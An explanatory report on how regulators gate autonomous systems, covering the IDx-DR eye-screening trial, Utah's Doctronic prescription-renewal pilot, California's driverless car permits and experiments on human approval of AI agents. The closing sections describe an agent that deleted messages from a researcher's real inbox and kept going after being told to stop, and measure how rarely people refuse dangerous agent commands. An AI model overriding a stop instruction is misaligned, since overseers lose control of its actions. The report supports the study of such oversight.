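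### The trial behind IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't caught in time. People with diabetes therefore need regular eye exams, but many skip them. To use IDx-DR, a staff member at an ordinary doctor's office photographs both retinas and uploads the pictures. The software checks their quality and returns one of two results: the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or the patient should be tested again in 12 months. Nobody has to approve the diagnosis, although IDx-DR isn't an agent, because it uses no tools and takes no further steps.

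Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) described the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist, founded the company that made the device. The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known diabetic eye disease at ten primary care sites. After brief training, staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures that the software analyzed. Specialist photographers then took wider images and scans of the same eyes, and graders at a reading center in Wisconsin used these to decide who had the disease. The graders had better images than the software and did not see its results.

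The trial had preset thresholds for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test clears.

| Measure | Threshold | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

These figures cover 819 people with complete results. Abràmoff and colleagues adjusted the figures because the trial had recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes. Specificity was well above its threshold. Sensitivity was about two points above its threshold of 85%, but its confidence interval starts below that, so the true figure could have been too low. IDx-DR would have failed a stricter rule that required the whole interval to lie above 85%.

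The FDA limited the device to adults aged 22 and over. It excluded pregnant patients because their eye disease can worsen quickly. It also excluded people who had had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye, people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, and people previously diagnosed with serious retinal disease. Most of these patients need an eye doctor anyway, and a false all-clear could do them the most harm.

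### Errors among 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 patients have readable photographs and 10% of them have more than mild disease. Of the 100 with the disease, the device would detect 87 and miss 13. Of the 900 without it, the device would clear 816 and wrongly refer 84. Both error counts depend on how common the disease is.

| Share with the disease | Missed | Wrongly referred | Share of referrals that are correct |
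|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 88 | 33% |
| 10% | 13 | 84 | 51% |
| 20% | 26 | 74 | 70% |

A patient referred by mistake loses an afternoon and perhaps the price of an exam, while a patient whose disease is missed may go untreated for a year, or longer if the next test also misses it.

IDx accepted liability for the device's diagnoses and carried malpractice insurance. The doctor's office was still responsible for testing the right patients and acting on the results. The 13 patients the device missed could therefore hold IDx responsible, not just a family doctor who had never read the images. Liability also gave the company a financial reason to keep the device within its limits.

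The device did less well in some ordinary clinics. *Validation of automated screening for referable diabetic retinopathy with the IDx-DR device in the Hoorn Diabetes Care System* (Van der Heijden and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 1,415 people in a Dutch diabetes program. Only 898, or 63%, had photographs good enough for both the experts and the device to grade, compared with 96% in the American trial. Sensitivity was 91% under one grading scheme but 68% under another that counted more people as diseased. With 8% of people diseased under the second scheme, the device would miss about 26 of every 1,000 people screened.

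A later trial measured whether the device got more people examined. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to get either an AI exam during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed an exam, but only 22% of the others did. The device misses 13% of cases, but it can still find far more disease than referrals do because most referred patients don't get examined.

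### Changing a device after authorization

The version of IDx-DR in the trial did not learn or change during use. Makers of newer devices often want to update their software, but they normally need the FDA's agreement before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress let them ask for that agreement in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA guidance from December 2024 calls for three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can release any change that complies with it without a new application.

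For example, the maker of an eye test might want to support a second camera. Its plan could require the updated test to exceed 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity on photographs from 1,000 new patients. The maker could not release a version that reached only 84% sensitivity. It also couldn't use the plan to add a test for glaucoma, because that would change what the device is for.

Such a plan could also address the problem banks have with vendors' updates, since the maker and the regulator agree on the retest before the update exists. Writing one is harder for a product built on another company's language model, because the maker may not know what that company will change next. The maker could still promise to run the same tests on every new model, with fresh cases each time, and to keep using the old model until the new one passes.

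### The FDA and medical chatbots in 2026

An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots as of July 2026. Perrone (2026) adds in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the agency had indicated it would take a hands-off approach, at least under the current administration. The FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care, but states license the people who practice medicine. An agent that renews prescriptions arguably falls under both FDA and state authority.

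A 2016 federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its advice. An agent that acts before any professional looks at the case would not fit that exemption. Doctronic, the company in Utah's program, argues instead that its AI takes part in the practice of medicine and so comes under state law. Some experts told Perrone that the company had moved into an area the FDA regulates. Its executives would not say whether they had asked for the agency's permission. Utah's agreement with Doctronic leaves the question open by making the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs.

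### What Utah agreed to

Utah's program rests on Senate Bill 149, a 2024 law that created the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office can waive specific state rules for one company for a limited time if the regulator for that industry also signs the agreement. In October 2025, the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic. The office published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The division promised not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice when Doctronic's AI renews a prescription under the agreement.

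A patient who is running out of blood pressure pills proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system compares the label with a national prescription record run by Surescripts. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If everything fits its guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

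Utah has changed several terms since the signing. The newer terms below come mainly from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Subject | Signed agreement | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 192 listed; no controlled substances | Flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (for headaches) removed |
| Doctor approves before the pharmacy gets the renewal | First 250 patients | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group; the office must approve the move to the next phase |
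| Doctor checks afterward | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% each month | Same general sequence |
| Insurance | No requirement | Malpractice insurance that covers AI, or self-insurance |
| Reporting | Monthly figures on renewals, refusals, agreement with doctors, complaints and known harm | The office says it verifies key figures |
| Term | 12 months | Ends October 2026 unless the office decides to continue it |

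The list also excludes injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Yet the memorandum proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory results on file before it renews three drugs that prevent blood clots, and recommends a blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone. The office evidently came to think that some drugs on the list needed more monitoring than the original terms provided for.

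### Who answers for a bad renewal

A licensed doctor's name appears on every renewal, even if no doctor has examined it. The office says this keeps a practitioner accountable. Patients can sue, but under the agreement, the state won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient.

Doctronic's terms of service made it seem harder to sue the company. The office found a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and another that capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. It now says its agreements prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

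IDx accepted liability for its diagnoses when it brought its device to market, while Utah had to correct Doctronic's terms after patients had begun using the service. The insurance requirement also doesn't guarantee that a large claim will be paid, because a company that insures itself can pay only if it has the money.

The agreement sets no deadline for reporting a serious injury. Utah has since approved pilots in which AI may diagnose conditions such as mild acne and recommend treatment. Under these pilots, companies must report a severe injury within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every case.

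### What 250 checked renewals can show

Under the original plan, Doctronic could have moved to the second phase after 250 patients. If doctors had found no mistakes, the 3/*n* rule would have put the upper bound on the error rate at 1.2% for the mix of drugs as a whole. But the list had 192 drugs, an average of little more than one patient per drug, so the pilot could have reached the second phase before anyone had checked a renewal for some of the drugs.

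Counting 250 prescriptions in each medication group is a clear improvement. The agreement's drug list has nine classes, and if the groups match them, doctors would check at least 2,250 renewals in the first phase. If they found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% for each group but higher for individual drugs. For example, if only 50 of the 250 renewals in the blood-clot group were for rivaroxaban, the error rate for that drug could still be as high as 6%.

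The second phase adds evidence because doctors review each of the next 1,000 patients' renewals, though only after the pharmacy has received them. If doctors found no mistakes in all 1,250 renewals from the first two phases, the upper bound on the error rate would fall to 0.24%. In the third phase, the bound depends on volume. With 10,000 renewals a month and a 5% sample, doctors would check 500, and finding no mistakes in those would still be consistent with as many as 60 bad renewals that month.

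All these figures are reliable only if the reviewing doctors notice mistakes. They also measure mistakes in judgment rather than injuries. As long as a doctor approves every renewal first, the pilot can't show what happens to patients who take drugs the AI should not have renewed.

### The first results

Seven months after the launch, doctors were still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state had published results for the first five months. The table converts the state's percentages into outcomes for 1,000 requests.

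| AI's action | Doctors' view | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information; second doctor agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Doctor agreed with that | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

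The state combines the first two rows and reports that in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended renewal, at least one doctor agreed. This method favors the AI because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer method would also send a second doctor a random sample of the cases the first approved. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Even if that is right, the doctors and the AI may miss the same things, because the doctors judged each case on information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, for example, the doctor might not know to ask either.

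The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. Utah has begun an independent evaluation. An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents in about three months and rated the disagreements between doctors and the AI as no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk." Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

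Doctronic's agreement names the measures the company must report but sets no pass marks for them. Utah set pass marks for Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's first reviewers agreed with 91% of its recommended renewals. Even the generous figure of 97% would have fallen short of Legion's first pass mark, if Utah counted agreement the same way for both companies.

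Legion's first pass mark is also less strict than it looks, because an AI with four disagreements in 250 cases (1.6%) would pass even though its true disagreement rate could be almost 4%.

### Doctors' objections

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked Utah to suspend the program. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires someone to reassess the patient, because side effects and new drug interactions can make an old prescription unsafe. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The board can only advise and could not stop the program, but it now has a working group that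 reviews new proposals.

The most practical dispute concerns medical records. The Surescripts record shows which drugs a patient has received, but usually not whether the patient has a failing kidney or a new pregnancy. In its May memorandum, the office defended the pilot by comparing it with ordinary practice, in which doctors often approve refills from a queue with little review and a Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill without reaching the doctor. The office also conceded that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing information matters most for chronic disease, which the pilot treats. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit with a clinician, but still serve those who refuse.

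The Cicero Institute, a research group that promotes AI in medicine, attributes the opposition mainly to health workers' economic fears. Doctors do benefit financially from paid visits, but their warnings about particular drugs can be judged on their merits. Utah removed flecainide after board members raised concerns about such drugs, and proposed extra checks for blood thinners.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy who sits on Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, has warned of "scope creep," in which a vendor makes major changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the original received (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). The concern is realistic here because, after the first results, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This might speed up some of the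 87 cases in 1,000 where the system was overcautious, but it could also let through some of the 193 that needed a doctor. The agreement doesn't specify whether doctors must restart their count after such a change. A change control plan like the FDA's would settle that in advance.

### A trial or a widening permission

Both approvals rely on comparing software with experts, but the IDx-DR comparison is stronger. Graders in that trial had better images than the software and did not know its answers, whereas the doctors in Utah work for the company and start their reviews from the AI's recommendation. The American College of Physicians (2026) argues that agreement rates alone cannot show that the Utah system is safe to act by itself. It wants independent evidence on missed problems, medication errors and wrongful refusals before Utah ends prior review.

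Doctronic had little evidence about refills when it started. Its proposal cited a diagnosis study written by company scientists, in which its AI and a doctor reached the same main diagnosis in 81% of 500 telehealth consultations. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

A gradual rollout can still reveal problems that a trial misses. Little in the American trial of IDx-DR suggested that a Dutch program would have so many unreadable photographs. Utah can also end its agreement at any time and for any reason, and it can keep a doctor in charge of blood thinners while the AI renews allergy pills by itself. A trial that had to test every drug on the list before launch would be slow and expensive, and patients who run out of medicine would wait in the meantime.

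Utah could get much of the strength of a trial without stopping the program. Before a medication group advances, the state could pick 300 requests at random and give each patient's full medical record to an independent doctor who has not seen the AI's answer. It would decide beforehand how many unsafe renewals and needless referrals it could tolerate. If the AI renewed none of the 300 unsafely, the upper bound on unsafe renewals would be 1% of requests. That might be good enough for allergy pills, but for rivaroxaban the state could require 3,000 requests or keep requiring a doctor's review.

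## Driverless cars in California

A driverless car company in California must apply for a new permit at each stage, whereas Utah moves its prescription AI from full review to spot checks under a single agreement. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the three permits, which cover testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. To carry passengers, the company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The DMV adopted its current rules in April 2026 and is phasing some of them in, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

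### Three permits to drive and another to carry passengers

The table gives the main requirements for ordinary cars, from the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Heavy trucks need ten times as many miles.

| | Testing with a safety driver | Testing without one | Deployment without a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles on public roads beforehand | None, but the company must first test in controlled conditions | 50,000 with a safety driver | Another 50,000 without one |
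| Safety evidence | A safety case | A safety case and results from the earlier tests | A safety case, plus the past year's miles, crashes, hard braking and breakdowns in traffic |
| Ability to pay damages | $5 million in insurance, a bond or self-insurance | The same | Further proof, on top of that for testing |
| Main limit | A driver in the seat who can take over immediately | Only the conditions the company has named | Cars that cannot drive themselves outside those conditions |
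| Passengers | Free rides only | Free rides only | Fares, with the CPUC's permission |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company proposes its own operating limits, including road types, weather and hours. To widen them later, the company generally needs 25,000 more test miles and an updated safety case. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, lists seven kinds of change that require a new application, including a change in the days of operation.

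Companies must report collisions, miles driven, hard braking, system failures and "immobilizations," in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to drive or haul it away. Each deployed car must record sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. Companies must also answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. If local officials close off an emergency zone, the company has two minutes to direct its cars out.

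Meeting the mileage requirement is, by itself, only weak evidence that a car rarely crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American auto insurers, published figures in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) which imply that human drivers in four cities had about four police-reportable crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have about an 82% chance of covering 50,000 miles without such a crash, and a car that crashed twice as often would still have about a 67% chance. Hard braking happens more often than crashes, so the DMV can learn more from it in the same number of miles, provided the company reports it fully.

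The California DMV relies partly on the company's judgment. Before deployment, the company must certify that it has tested its vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe for public roads. DMV officials review the safety case and can choose to consult outside experts.

The CPUC has separate requirements for carrying passengers free and for charging fares, as CPUC (2026) explains in a letter to Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The DMV and the CPUC can take very different amounts of time to make decisions. The DMV approved a much larger operating area for Waymo on November 21, 2025, according to Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026). Waymo asked the CPUC in January 2026 to approve a passenger safety plan for that area, and the CPUC approved it on August 14.

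That approval extended Waymo's service from six counties to 18, where most Californians live. It covered freeways and city streets, day and night, in rain and fog but not widespread snow or ice. Steven Greenhut, in R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, saw "really no downside" to the expansion. Two months later, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the freeways.

### How Cruise lost its permits

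The DMV had imposed a broader suspension three years earlier on Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On August 10, 2023, the CPUC voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while officials investigated, and Cruise agreed.

On October 2, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023). The software did not recognize that the woman was under the car when it tried to pull over, which is normally a sensible precaution after a crash.

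The day after the collision, Cruise showed the DMV video of it. PowerNation's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxis Claiming GM “Misrepresented” The Autonomous Cars’ Safety* quotes the DMV's order, which states that officials did not see the car pull over and that Cruise did not disclose any movement after the first stop. The DMV learned of that movement from another government agency.

Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole recording in meetings with regulators, but that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing it all. The staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it, which left officials to notice it in the video themselves.

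On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, with immediate effect and no end date (California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023)). Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* also reports that the DMV suspended the permits partly because Cruise failed to disclose the full details. Cruise could still test with a safety driver (Motor Authority's *Cruise parks robotaxis in California after DMV pulls permit*), so it was effectively left with only the first permit.

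In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the CPUC and $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. It also admitted to filing a false report with NHTSA and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. These penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were small for a company that had cost General Motors billions, and losing permission to operate did much more damage. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

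Misrepresentation was a separate ground for suspension because the DMV gets most of its evidence from the companies it regulates. Cruise could fix the software's failure to detect a person under the car, and it recalled its fleet to update the software, but officials could not learn from an update whether Cruise had left anything out of its other crash reports. A retailer could put the same rule in its contract with the vendor of an AI agent, so that the agent loses its access to payments if the vendor hides a serious failure, even if the agent's error rate is still within the agreed limit.

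If the DMV punished every failure as severely as concealment, a company could expect to lose all its permits over any bad crash and would have less to gain from reporting one candidly. The 2026 rules give the DMV milder options: it can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in certain weather.

### The freeway ban on Waymo

The DMV used one of those options against Waymo on November 11, 2026. On November 5, three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries and called the episodes largely isolated.

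The DMV disagreed because Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo also paused freeway rides and filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones. After it resumed the rides later in the year, its cars entered another closure.

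The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard." Under its rules, this means a substantial likelihood of severe injury if officials finish investigating before they act, so the DMV didn't have to wait for a car to hit a construction worker. Three cars entered the same closure, which shows how a fleet on shared software can repeat a mistake.

Waymo may still carry passengers on California's ordinary streets. To return to the freeways, it must show that its driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not set a timetable. The order covers only California, but Waymo also stopped its driverless freeway rides in other states. The company says it continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

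### Waymo's record compared with human drivers

Waymo funds and publishes the largest comparison with human drivers, and it employs the researchers. The comparison covers more than 220 million miles without a human driver in five areas, through March 2026 (Waymo, 2026). An earlier Waymo study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and sorted crashes into 11 types. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarizes the 2025 study's main results. The IIHS study is smaller, but Waymo neither ran nor funded it.

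| Study | Miles without a driver | Who paid | Reduction in crashes per mile, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, June 2026 | 220 million | Waymo | Serious injury or death: 94%; any injury: 82%; airbag deployed: 82% |
| *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* | 56.7 million | Waymo | Serious injury: 85%; at intersections: 96%; with pedestrians: 92%; with cyclists and motorcyclists: 82% |
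| IIHS, July 2026 | About 50 million | Auto insurers | Worth reporting to the police: 68%; any injury: 81%; single vehicle: 85% |

The choice of human baseline greatly affects how safe driverless cars appear. Companies with driverless cars must report crashes to NHTSA, and until a change in 2025 these included events as minor as scraping the car's underside on the way into a parking lot. People report far less, and IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. Comparing the two sets of records directly would make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

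IIHS therefore removed duplicates and irrelevant reports, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. An airbag deployment counted, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. Of 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024, 22% qualified, including 64 involving Waymo cars without a driver. Waymo would have had about 200 such crashes at the rate of human drivers, who covered about 222 billion miles in the same places over the same period.

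The 68% reduction is based on only 64 crashes, so allowing for chance, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 60% to 75%. That range doesn't include the uncertainty from the researchers' judgments about which crashes to count. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

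Waymo's figure for serious injuries depends on even fewer crashes. Waymo reports 47 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of the expected 50. Because of chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, though even 82% would be a very large improvement.

The comparison covers 220 million miles, still too few to establish how often the cars are involved in deaths. RAND calculated that this would take 275 million miles even if there were no deaths.

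The human average also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes. Beating that average is a good reason to let a robotaxi replace ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show that the robotaxi drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. These studies also provide little evidence about freeways, so the DMV could accept every number in the table and still have good reason to close freeways to robotaxis. In early 2026, Waymo was still comparing its cars with human drivers on surface streets, and the IIHS data end in 2024, before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public.

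Insurance claims provide a baseline that doesn't depend on police reports. According to R Street Institute, a 2024 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, which worked with Waymo, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's vehicles than for human-driven ones. Several methods with different weaknesses have found that Waymo has an advantage, so it is hard to attribute that result to one flawed baseline.

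The evidence covers only Waymo, which published its mileage voluntarily. Other companies did not, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the federal system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. California's new requirement to report miles should make it easier to compare companies there.

### What a safety case contains

Suppose a company wants to run driverless cars on Los Angeles freeways. Its safety case starts from the claim that the cars pose no unreasonable risk there. The company then divides that claim into smaller ones: the cars detect closed lanes, obey police who are slowing traffic, stop safely if a sensor fails, and can reach a remote assistant when they need help. Each needs evidence. For closed lanes, this might be 2,000 simulated closures, 300 closures on a test track, and records of real freeway drives with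 a safety driver in the car.

The company also has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. If every simulated closure had neat rows of upright cones, the 2,000 trials would be weak evidence of how the cars would handle a work zone at night where a truck has knocked over half the cones. A reviewer can challenge the company's explanation even if the cars passed every trial. When three cars drive into a real closure, the claim about closed lanes fails, but the claims about city streets may still hold. The DMV's restriction on Waymo roughly followed that pattern.

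California now requires a safety case for all three permits. The rules list 14 elements, including likely hazards, test failures, cybersecurity, misuse by passengers and the investigation of crashes. For driverless cars, the company must also report the average and maximum delays in communication between the car and its remote assistants. The rules set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable risk", so officials must judge whether the safety case is good enough.

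The United Nations took a similar approach on June 24, 2026, when its vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The forum's proposal for a global technical regulation requires a safety case, a company-wide system for managing safety, virtual, track and real-world tests, and monitoring after the cars go on sale (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). According to a GlobalAutoRegs session report, the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests.

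UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents the rules as a way to prevent each country from setting different ones, though they still depend on national governments to apply them. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as a framework for the countries that sign up to it. In the United States, federal regulators would have to write it into national rules before it bound carmakers. Carmakers there currently certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards.

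In the United Kingdom, the government's code of practice advises companies to write a safety case before they test self-driving vehicles on public roads. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for principles that would make authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than the human average in the Waymo studies, which includes careless drivers.

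A safety case suits driving because no fixed test could cover every road, and a company could tune its software to pass a test it knew in advance. But the company chooses both the argument and the evidence, so the method works only if reviewers have the time, skill and access to look for what is missing. A short-staffed agency might do better with a crude test that it runs itself.

### Applying the car rules to office agents

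Much of California's system would work for the refund agent. The retailer could require 3,000 checked recommendations before the agent pays anyone, and another 3,000 small payments before raising the limit. The cap in the payment tool would match California's rule that deployed cars must be unable to drive themselves outside their approved conditions. If the agent began to mishandle claims about broken kettles, the retailer could return those claims to a clerk and let the agent keep refunding lost parcels.

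The retailer could also copy the reports on hard braking by counting how often the payment tool blocks a refund above the cap. Each blocked refund is something the agent should not have attempted, though no money has left the account. If the count rose from two a week to 20, the finance director would have a warning long before the losses appeared.

Exposure is harder to measure for most office agents than for driverless cars. Driving can be counted in miles, although freeway and city miles differ, and governments estimate how many miles people drive. Refunds are nearly as easy to count. An assistant that answers email, books travel and edits contracts has no such unit. If it makes one serious mistake in 100 requests, and each request takes 20 steps, its vendor can truthfully advertise one serious mistake in 2,000 steps. The buyer should choose the unit before the test and count contracts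 separately from travel bookings.

Human baselines are also scarcer in offices than on the roads. Police and insurers have recorded car crashes for decades, but few employers know how often their clerks wrongly refuse a refund. The retailer could create a baseline by giving 2,000 old complaints to both the agent and a group of clerks, while senior staff decide the right answers without seeing those the agent or clerks gave. If the clerks got 40 wrong and the agent 20, the difference would probably not be due to chance. The retailer would still need to check whether the agent's 20 mistakes cost more than the clerks' 40.

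An office agent's record can also go out of date faster than Waymo's, because fraudsters deliberately look for ways to fool the agent, which construction crews don't do to Waymo's cars. Fraudsters will rewrite their messages until one gets a refund, then share the wording that worked. The retailer should therefore give recent refunds more weight than old ones, and keep testing the agent with new attacks even after a year without losses.

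## How well human approval works as a safeguard

The retailer plans to let its agent pay small refunds alone but still require a clerk's approval for refunds above $200. That approval protects the retailer only if the clerk stops incorrect refunds. Gatekeepers usually test an agent before they rely on a person to approve its actions, but they also need to know how well that person catches mistakes.

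### Four ways to involve a person

The phrase "human in the loop" covers four arrangements, which differ mainly in when the person can act.

| Arrangement | For the refund agent | What it needs most | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before each action | A clerk approves every refund | Enough time for each one | The clerk stops reading |
| Consent above a threshold | A clerk approves refunds above $200 | A threshold that separates risky refunds from safe ones | Many small errors get through |
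| Monitoring with power to stop | A manager watches payments and can cut off the agent's login | Early warnings and a stop that works | Money leaves before the manager reacts |
| Review afterward | A clerk checks a sample the next day | Good records and errors that staff can undo | Harm comes to light late |

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that an overseer must know the system's limits, see what it does, be able to control it and step in soon enough to affect the outcome. The overseer also needs permission to disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not hurt an overseer's career, even where the employer measures throughput. For example, a clerk whose bonus depends on refunds cleared per hour has a good reason to agree with the agent.

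People overseeing an AI agent need the technical means to control it as well as the formal authority. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

### Experiments on approving agents' actions

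The largest experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

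An automated check built into Claude Code blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product, which it wanted to make the default. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, so programmers may be more careful in real work. Ordinary users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves.

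In two smaller experiments, people stopped far more bad actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

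| Experiment | People in this group | Bad requests each person saw | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding | 1,053 | One, among many | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt that states the consequence | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

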